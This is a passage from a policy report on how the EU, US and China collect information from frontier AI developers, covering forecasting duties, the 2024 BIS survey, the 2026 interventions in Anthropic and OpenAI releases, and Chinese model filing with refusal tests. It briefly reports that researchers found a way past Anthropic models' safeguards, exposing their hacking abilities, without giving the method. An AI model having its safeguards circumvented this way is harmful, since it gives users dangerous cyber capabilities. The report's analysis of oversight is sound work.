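| Developer's own threshold crossed | Signatories; large California developers, through published summaries | Usually at release | Depends on the threshold | Fine a developer that ignores its framework; restrict the model |
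| Safeguard failure | Signatories | Within a reasonable time | Well, if the model is highly capable | Test the model, then request mitigation |
| Theft of weights | Signatories; California developers only if someone is hurt | 5 days in the EU; 15 in California | Depends on the model's abilities | Alert police; warn operators |
| Internal use | Large California developers | Every three months | Depends on the developer's assessment | Amend the law; in the EU, request information |
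| Share of AI research done by AI | Nobody as a figure; signatories describe the use | At release, then in updates | Only indirectly | Shorten reporting intervals; test sooner |
| Incidents | Signatories; California developers | 2–15 days in the EU; 24 hours to 15 days in California | Well for repeats | Warn operators; restrict or recall the model; fine a developer at fault |

### Forecasting the next risk tier

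Most of these facts describe existing models, but Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a forecast. For each systemic risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.5 also commits signatories to make best efforts to gather relevant information after release.

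The Code makes tiers compulsory for specified risks. The METR template lists four main ones: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory using those categories must therefore make at least four forecasts. These form part of its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted within five business days of the signatory confirming it. The American state laws contain no similar duty.

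A forecast is useful because preparation takes time. Suppose the AI Office needs six months to build a test for advanced hacking ability, and being unprepared would be ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. It should start work once the chance of a developer reaching the next tier within six months exceeds 10%. The office can read that chance from a probability distribution over dates, but not from a range of "six to eighteen months" unless the developer also gives the chance of an earlier crossing.

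Forecasts could justify preparing tests, requesting information or advising infrastructure operators to strengthen their defences, but hardly a restriction, since the model doesn't exist yet. The Code also treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a developer whose forecast proves wrong hasn't necessarily broken a commitment.

The forecasting duty can go wrong in several ways. Developers define their own tiers, so a forecast of "tier 3 next spring" may mean different things at two companies. A developer can also set its next tier so high that the forecast date stays far off. Signatories must update their frameworks when circumstances change, but the fixed review comes only once a year, which is a long time in this field. The AI Office can compare old forecasts with later Model Reports, but each developer will cross few tiers, so it will take years to learn whose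 forecasts to trust.

Someone also has to use the forecasts. In a statement published with the Code in 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI development and think through what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a technical foresight unit. Without something like it, officials might not read the forecasts until after the predicted model arrives.

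The Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code, discussed the forecasting duty in March 2026. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered model safety, systemic risk management and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The forum is a sensible place to agree on a common format for forecasts, and the Code already allows developers to use joint forecasts and surveys. Joint forecasts would also make it easier for companies to be candid, because none would have to be the only one predicting a dangerous model. But an industry average could obscure the fact that one developer is about to reach a higher risk tier.

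### Fixed triggers or discretion

Few laws specify what a government must do when a developer reports a particular value. Crossing a compute threshold gives the developer more duties, but it doesn't oblige officials to do anything about that model. When a California developer reports an incident, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the report and include it in anonymised annual statistics, but it doesn't require any further response.

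Legislators have considered stronger rules, such as the provisions in California's SB 1047 for fully shutting down models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. CSIS found no such measure in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, and attributed the change partly to feedback from AI companies. Legislators would also struggle to write models' dangerous properties into a rule because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, researchers still disagree about what those properties are.

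The case for fixed triggers is that everyone knows the consequences in advance. Developers can plan for them, and officials can act without having to defend each decision against a powerful company. A fixed response also gives regulators the credible threat they need to get developers to report.

It is much easier for a government not to act when the law gives it a choice. Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies "where necessary and appropriate", and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical dialogues with developers as the first tool of choice. Starting with dialogue is reasonable when a company cooperates, but the Act doesn't define when a dialogue has failed. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so if it had not used them by December, that would be weak evidence that it never will.

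Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. The chairs drafted the Code's safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5–15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If officials had to investigate every model that crossed the threshold, they would spend most of their time on unremarkable ones. They could still miss a dangerous smaller model, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

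Companies can also change their behavior to avoid a fixed trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may keep models just below a compute threshold. A trigger based on test scores would be even easier to avoid, because the developer decides how hard to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to companies instead, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This would cover internal activities, and officials would not have to count the computing operations used for each model. But the proposal only determines who should be regulated, and officials would still have to decide what to do when a report is alarming.

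Developers' own frameworks are a partial compromise, since a company chooses its own triggers and is then legally bound by them. But the company can change a trigger as a model approaches it. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to explain the change, so the public may not learn of a looser threshold until after the developer has relied on it.

A better compromise would make only the government's first step mandatory. A theft of model weights, or a forecast above a set probability, could require the authority to decide within a few days whether to investigate, and to record its reasons. Officials couldn't ignore the report, but they would still decide whether to order recalls or impose fines. A badly chosen trigger would then waste some staff time rather than block a safe model.

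## The United States federal record, 2023 to 2026

Federal law required frontier developers to report to the government for less than 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025. During that time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, sent developers a compulsory survey and proposed a rule to make reporting quarterly. Since then federal officials have relied mostly on what developers agree to show them, though by mid-2026 developers had good reason not to refuse.

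### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. BIS set out the duties in its proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024). Developers had to report:

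- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the developer had done in response;
- other information about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

The order required reports on models above a compute threshold, which was lower for biological models. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

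The choice of a defence law affected what the reports were for. BIS listed the decisions it expected them to inform, such as whether to stimulate the development of particular models, which models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers, and whether to invest in defences against adversaries who might use a model to build weapons. A candid report on a model's hacking ability could change any of these decisions. But BIS didn't list delaying a dangerous model, and the proposed rule would have given it no power to do so, only to ask questions and demand corrections. Even accurate reports would therefore have had no value for the release decision in the earlier worked example.

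### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Biden's order. It already surveyed important industries for the Defense Department and other agencies, so it didn't need a new regulation for this survey. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop qualifying models. BIS later confirmed that it had collected information this way, but its Federal Register notice doesn't give the number of companies surveyed or any findings.

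The notice estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in September 2024. That range is oddly wide, given that BIS had surveyed the most likely candidates eight months earlier. BIS also wrote that the compute threshold was higher than all or virtually all models in use, citing a public article by Epoch AI instead of its own survey. The Defense Production Act may explain both choices, because it forbids publishing such survey answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Still, a reader of the notice can't tell whether officials learned anything from the survey that Epoch hadn't already published.

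The proposed rule would have required a company to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company whose activity stopped would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS left the biological models to a separate survey.

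The rule also specified how to count operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, which the rule counted as two operations. Counting it as one could halve a company's total.

BIS estimated that the new reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. If only 15 companies shared the work, each would spend around 330 hours. That is very little for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, so the reports would have been worth writing even if they improved government decisions only slightly.

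Timing was a bigger weakness. The six-month planning window would have given BIS early notice of most large training runs, since companies usually plan them well ahead. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a two-month run immediately would have missed the 15 April notification date and finished training in June, before the next date on 15 July. BIS would have sent its questions after that notification, and the answers, including the safety test results, might not have arrived until mid-August, when the company could already have released the model.

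The proposed reporting requirements never came into force. The public could comment until 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a mid-November copy of the rule, lists it as not finalised. President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day in office, before regular reporting began.

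The survey answers remained confidential after the revocation because the Defense Production Act, not the order, protects them. The 2024 notice cannot show what BIS did with them afterward. They would have lost much of their value by then, because they described companies' plans as of early 2024 and the quarterly updates meant to keep them current never started.

### Whether the survey changed a decision

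If the survey influenced policy, it most likely did so through export controls, since BIS handled both. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. BIS had surveyed developers about the security of their weights a year before the rule, but this timing can't establish that officials relied on the answers or would have written a different rule without them.

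The survey's one visible effect on policy was that companies that had completed it would not have had to report the same facts again under the quarterly rule, which would only have saved paperwork. BIS's notice doesn't name any decision about a model, a test or an export that the survey changed. Because the survey collected one round of answers from a handful of companies, the lack of a named decision is weak evidence against compulsory reporting.

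### Testing by agreement

Under Biden, the Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute tested models that developers chose to share. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

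NIST's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't include every frontier developer. Coverage improved in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

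Access to a model has an advantage over a written report because testers can look for dangerous abilities themselves, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result or avoid running a test. But the 2024 survey covered matters that testers can't learn from using a finished model, such as training plans, the location of clusters and the security of weights. The survey was also compulsory, whereas a developer can leave a voluntary program when officials most need to see its model.

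Outsiders can learn little about what the tests found. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to people cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). An Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), found in November that publication had stopped and that officials had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the President could give the center more influence. Both could be right, since officials might use the test results more while the public has less chance of checking how.

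### Two interventions in June 2026

Federal officials intervened in two major releases in June 2026, and that month provides the best evidence of what governments can do with information when companies have no duty to report it. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May over concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

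Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export-control order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It required a licence before any foreign national could access them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government didn't publish the order. The public account of the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic and the press.

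Mayer Brown summarises reporting that the order followed a warning from another American company. The company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, giving users access to the models' full hacking abilities. If this is right, the warning probably passes the test for a changed decision, because officials acted on it and had no obvious reason to impose the order that week without it. But the warning came from a third party, and no law required anyone to send it.

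The abandoned 2024 rule might not have helped. BIS would have learned about the models' hacking abilities, because it wanted red-team results on finding and exploiting software flaws, but Anthropic had already announced those abilities in April. The new information in June was that the safeguards could fail, and under quarterly reporting a weakness discovered in early June could have gone unreported until July or August. A duty to report safeguard failures within days would have suited this case much better, but no federal rule has ever imposed one.

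On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Officials took longer to accept the release of Fable 5. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic first had to explain and demonstrate the software that blocks dangerous requests. This is a commentator's account rather than an official record, but it suggests that technical evidence from a developer helped change the government's position.

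In the second intervention, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

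The government changed a release after a developer gave it information in advance, but it is less clear which information mattered. Officials may have seen something alarming in the model's capabilities, or they may have decided after the Anthropic affair to slow any model with similar abilities, in which case they needed only the launch date. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned a preview of the model but no CAISI test result, so it remains unproven that CAISI's own testing has ever delayed or altered a release.

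The two cases also make it hard to call the federal program voluntary. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. That description is reasonable, because a developer that saw Anthropic lose its customers overnight would be reluctant to refuse a request. A credible threat also gives developers a reason to share favorable information, as the theory of disclosure predicts. But the threat's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to software is not an export, and an Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order.

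Companies can also delay models for their own reasons. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The stated test for extending the delay was the company's own judgment, so this delay shouldn't count as an effect of government testing.

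### The position in December 2026

No federal reporting duty was in force at the start of December 2026. The government's main channel for information from developers was the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, whose details were not public. The White House had no plans to publish the framework when officials reviewed it with developers in August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covered was unclear. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House later declined to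 produce the key ones.

A separate accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, gives officials less information than its publicity suggested. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt strong internal controls and hire independent auditors to check them. But the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and by early November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

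The June order also created a channel for warnings about software. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that AI systems had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could quickly warn a hospital or power company about flaws in the software it uses, but it does not cover the dangers of a particular model.

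Congress has several proposals for compulsory rules. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The administration has tried to limit state AI regulation. Koonin, in an overview published by the Hoover Institution, describes a December 2025 executive order that sought to preempt it and a March 2026 framework that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. If the states lost their reporting laws before Congress passed its own, frontier developers might not owe regular reports to any American authority.

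## The record of China's algorithm and model filings

China began collecting filings more than a year before President Biden's order, and its registers now hold thousands of entries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two similarly named procedures. Algorithm filing is mostly paperwork, which a company can complete after launch. Model filing covers generative AI services for the public, and officials test those services before launch.

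### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing started in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that fill a news feed, rank search results or assign orders to delivery drivers. In January 2023 the "deep synthesis" rules extended filing to software that generates text, images, voices or video (Xie, Ren and Zhou, *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, 2026).

A company must file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise society. The filing rules don't define either phrase, and *AI Compliance in Practice (Part 1)*, by the lawyers Wang and Yang, advises companies to assume that any service giving information to the public may qualify. Under the deep synthesis rules, companies that supply the technology to other businesses must file too. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, reports that Baidu has therefore filed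 its Ernie model twice, once for its own app and website and once for business customers.

The company files on a CAC website within ten working days of starting the service. The Guangzhou industry and information technology bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* describes two stages. Officials first check the company's identity. The company then submits the algorithm with a signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text it proposes to publish.

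Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that the forms also cover data sources, model architecture, monthly active users and protections for children. The CAC has seven self-assessment templates for different types of algorithm. Those for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, and those for generative AI on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies have ten working days to report any change to their filings.

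### Model filing

On paper, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI added very little. Article 17 tells providers of public services to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 rules. In practice, the CAC built a second and much stricter procedure alongside the first. Chinese lawyers usually call it large-model filing, although the CAC's list is of services. The Guangzhou guide sets out the steps:

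1. The company gets a form from the provincial branch of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares documents, including a security assessment, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives officials test accounts, some with extra content moderation and some without.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they aren't satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits.
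5. The central CAC reviews the documents and tests the model again. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

Requiring two types of test account is clever because officials can see how much of a model's good behaviour depends on filters that a user might get around. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to make a similar comparison, but they run the tests themselves and report the results.

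A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, calls for refusal tests with at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A national standard that took effect in 2025 is now the working benchmark for model filing, according to Pi and colleagues. It also requires audits of training data and monitoring after release.

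Apps that only call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter process called registration. The local branch of the CAC handles it, and the company doesn't have to submit a security assessment. These apps still need to be registered before they can go online, according to the Beijing cyberspace administration's *Announcement of Registered Generative AI Services* (2026).

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | App registration |
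|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation, search, ranking, dispatch and generative algorithms | Generative AI services for the public | Public apps that call a filed model |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Review | Mostly a check of the forms | Document review and testing, by the province and then the central CAC | Local review without a security assessment |
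| Latest count | 5,822 entries, November 2025 | 1,245 services, 31 October 2026 | 955 apps, 31 October 2026 |

The first count comes from Pi and colleagues, and the others come from the CAC's *Announcement of Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). Companies usually complete algorithm filing before model filing, so adding the totals would count many services twice.

### What researchers found in the entries

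The CAC publishes only a small part of what companies file. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the first 30 algorithm entries, released in August 2022, in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Most entries were a single page. The entry for the "hot search" list on the social media platform Weibo described an algorithm that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

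Sheehan and Du then read the user manual for the filing website and found that officials receive much more. Companies must name every data set they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload the security self-assessment, which at the time could have been anything from cursory to comprehensive. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over the algorithms or their code.

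Later studies show that the CAC still releases little more about each algorithm than its name and type, the company, the product, the purpose and a filing number. It publishes the entries in batches of Word documents with no way to search across them, so researchers have had to compile their own databases.

The compiled entries are useful for studying the industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative AI tools in April 2025, about 22% from state-linked organisations and 0.5% from foreign companies. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. About 87% of the entries were for generative AI, and 76% of the organisations had filed only one algorithm. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records and described the industry as a free-for-all rather than the product of a central plan.

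The entries are much less useful for finding an important model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language model surprised foreign observers in January 2025, had appeared in the register seven months earlier, but nothing in its name and one-line description would have distinguished it. By April 2025, 971 entries included the words "large model", and Trivium China suspected that most were lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. Counting each company's filings doesn't help either, since Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 and DeepSeek had three. Some local governments also pay companies to file, which gives companies a reason to register unimportant products. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

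The list of filed models had 190 entries in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 at the end of 2025, and companies added another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October, the CAC reported 133 new services but a changed entry for only one existing service. Developers update their models far more often than that, so perhaps most updates don't alter the filed information, or companies don't report them. Either way, the list mostly describes services as they were when the CAC approved them.

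### What the filings leave out

The public entries have no field for training compute or for a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither the Guangzhou guide nor Pi and colleagues list a document on either subject. Officials may still receive this information, because the completed forms and self-assessments are confidential and could cover both.

The testing seems to focus on what a model will say. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, and all agreed that "content security" would be the main concern. Content security includes political control, since the 2023 measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". A model could pass a test of forbidden topics and still be very good at finding software flaws, a danger that the American and European regimes cover.

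The filing duty applies to services offered to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally or launch it abroad without a model filing. It also doesn't have to tell the CAC about a training run before starting it. Because filing isn't tied to compute, the maker of a simple image generator has the same basic duty to file as the developer of the country's most capable model, and the public entries don't show which model is more capable.

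### Launches that waited for approval

Even so, under model filing a service can't legally launch until Chinese officials approve it, a power that California's officials don't have. The lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to fine-tune its model several times before the CAC accepts it. If so, each rejection counts as a changed decision under the earlier test, because the company would otherwise have launched.

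The evidence for this comes from anonymous interviews, and it is hard to confirm with a named case because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may repeat this process for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, about 45% of which had completed filing. The other 55% can't be treated as a refusal rate, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer them to the public.

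Two well-known products show how China uses filing to control public release, but not what officials found. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) notes that Baidu opened Ernie Bot fully to the public around the start of September 2023, after filing and government approval. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, completed its filing in July 2026 along with six other services that run on phones, according to Xinhua's *Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026). Apple had launched it in the United States in October 2024. The CAC gave no application date or reasons, so some of the 21-month gap may be unrelated to its review.

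Filing ordinarily takes less time than this, and in February 2026 Beijing officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A two-month wait still matters to a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

The effect of the filed documents can't be separated from the effect of the tests, because the Guangzhou guide allows officials to send an application back after reviewing the documents, testing the model, or both. But a company that writes a flattering self-assessment still has to give officials an account for testing the model, so the documents probably matter less here than in a regime where officials only read them.

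### Enforcement after launch

Officials have acted against many more services after launch, but the public cases depend mainly on things anyone can see. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that its own review had found the apps lacked the permits required in China. Some app stores now require a filing number before they will list an app. For these checks, a store needs to know only that a filing exists, not what it contains.

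The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. One from November 2024 to February 2025 targeted platform algorithms that trap users in narrow content, manipulate trending lists, overwork delivery drivers or charge loyal customers more. The CAC told platforms to inspect themselves, then had local officials check the results. Companies had already filed self-assessments for many of these algorithms, so the request for a new inspection suggests that the filings weren't enough to identify the problems. The complaints were old; Sheehan and Du describe drivers' dangerous working conditions as a hot-button issue that the 2022 rules had already tried to address.

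A larger campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information in its first phase, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). Most of those products can't have had their own entry on the list of generative AI services, which had only 2,200 services and apps even by October. When the CAC launched a similar campaign in April 2025, it listed services that had skipped model filing or registration first among its targets. Officials have also acted against false AI-generated content that carried no label, according to the February issue of *AI Monthly*. Officials can find a missing label by checking the content, without using a filing.

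None of these cases appears to have depended on the contents of a filing. Secrecy may partly explain this, since the government's 2021 guidance promised severe punishment for violations that officials discover through filing. But the public evidence suggests that filings help enforcement mostly as a list of who has permission to operate.

### Register or licence

Scholars disagree about whether China's filing system is a register, which records who offers a service, or a licence, which makes the service depend on official approval. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was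 safe.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three procedures as one. Algorithm filing is a register, and companies find it fairly easy. Model filing is in effect a licence. App registration falls between the two, because an app needs it to go online but the review is much lighter than for model filing.

The law does not clearly cover how filing works in practice. Liu (2025) writes in *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Duty of Algorithm Recommendation Providers* that lawyers dispute the legal nature of algorithm filing, and argues that it should count as record-keeping rather than a grant of permission. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the repeated consultations and tests in model filing. A company that disagrees with the CAC about whether its model is ready therefore has little legal basis for a challenge.

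Unlike a plain register, a licensing requirement gives officials a credible threat, because a developer that withholds documents can't launch. The developer still has no reason to volunteer a danger that officials don't ask about.

A licence also delays safe services. In the earlier worked example, the burden of inspecting every model outweighed the benefit, and inspection made sense only after a warning. The CAC inspects every new public service, including many that pose no catastrophic risk. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models.

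### Whether filing taught regulators to write rules

Another view is that filing matters most for what officials learned from it. Sheehan and Du argued that before the registry, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that even a sketchy record would help them see where to demand more. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the registry as a tool that later regulations could reuse.

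The CAC built the filing system for recommendation algorithms, then reused it for deep synthesis, generative AI and, in 2025, requirements to label AI-generated content. Each time, companies and officials already had an online system, standard forms and some experience with both. Pi and colleagues say this let regulators add requirements without building a new system. This is probably the best-supported benefit of the Chinese system.

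It is harder to show that officials learned anything from the filings. Pi and colleagues write that registers help authorities spot risks and guide policy, but in their examples the government reuses the filing procedure rather than basing a rule on something a company filed. There are also other explanations for the rules. Sheehan's 2024 study traces them partly to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and ideas promoted by companies. Carnegie Endowment research (2025) describes AI policy moving between periods of growth and control. If that is right, the economy may have influenced the timing of the rules more than any filing did. A drafting record that cited a pattern in the self-assessments would be much better evidence that officials used the filings than the order in which the rules appeared.

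Officials seem to have learned from running the procedure. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and reduce its cost to companies. The number of apps using the lighter registration process then rose from 105 at the end of 2024 to 955 by October 2026. This shift fits the lawyer's account of an overloaded agency that wanted to concentrate on fewer cases, and it changed how the government regulates AI. But the lesson came from the number of filings, which officials could have counted without reading them.

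### Changes in 2026

The system expanded further in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January and gave AI governance a firmer legal basis, according to the January issue of the Merits & Tree digest. In April the CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the rules took effect in July. They require providers to manage security when they deploy, operate, upgrade and close a service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The CAC's November notice included one filed service of this kind, along with three more that run on phones.

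China is still planning a general AI law. Its economic planning agency called in July for faster work on the law, according to Merits & Tree. The law could settle whether model filing is a licence and specify what companies must prove to get one.

It could also change how early officials learn about a model. The 2025 standard already sets security requirements for a service's whole life cycle, but it works as a benchmark for model filing, which covers only services offered to the public. If the law extended such requirements to training runs and internal use, the CAC could learn about a dangerous model before its developer applies to offer it to the public, or even if the developer never plans to.

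## The record of notifications to the EU AI Office

The AI Office began receiving information about frontier models in August 2025, a year before it could fine a company for withholding it. A notification can reach the Office while a model is still in training, earlier than any filing China requires. But developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, so officials can't delay a launch until they are satisfied with the paperwork, as Chinese officials can. Three weeks after its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. Those questions are the best public evidence of what the first year of reporting left out.

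### What arrives without a request

Notification and incident reporting are the only duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that require developers to send the Commission information without being asked. Both apply only to systemic-risk models.

Article 52 of the Act requires a notification to include only the information necessary to show that the model meets the legal condition, which will usually be a compute figure above 10^25 FLOP. The developer may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, and the European Commission can accept or reject them. If the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months by giving detailed new reasons, according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. This information helps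 officials decide whether the extra duties apply, but they learn little from it about what the model can do.

The technical documentation, which developers give the Office only on request, is far more informative. Annex XI of the Act requires it to cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, compute and energy use. For a systemic-risk model, it must also describe how the developer tested the model and the results.

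Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the Office much of this information anyway, in their safety frameworks and Model Reports. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Developers that haven't signed must comply with the Act in another way, and the Act doesn't set a schedule for them to send equivalent reports.

Suppose a signatory decides on 1 March to train a model above the threshold and releases it on 1 September. Its notification is due by mid-March, but its Model Report isn't due until the release date at the earliest. For almost six months, officials know that a large model is coming and can read the developer's general safety framework, but they have no results from the model unless they ask for them.

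Older models can stay out of the record for longer. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, but developers of earlier models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This delay matters less over time because companies replace their models quickly.

### The first year, without penalties

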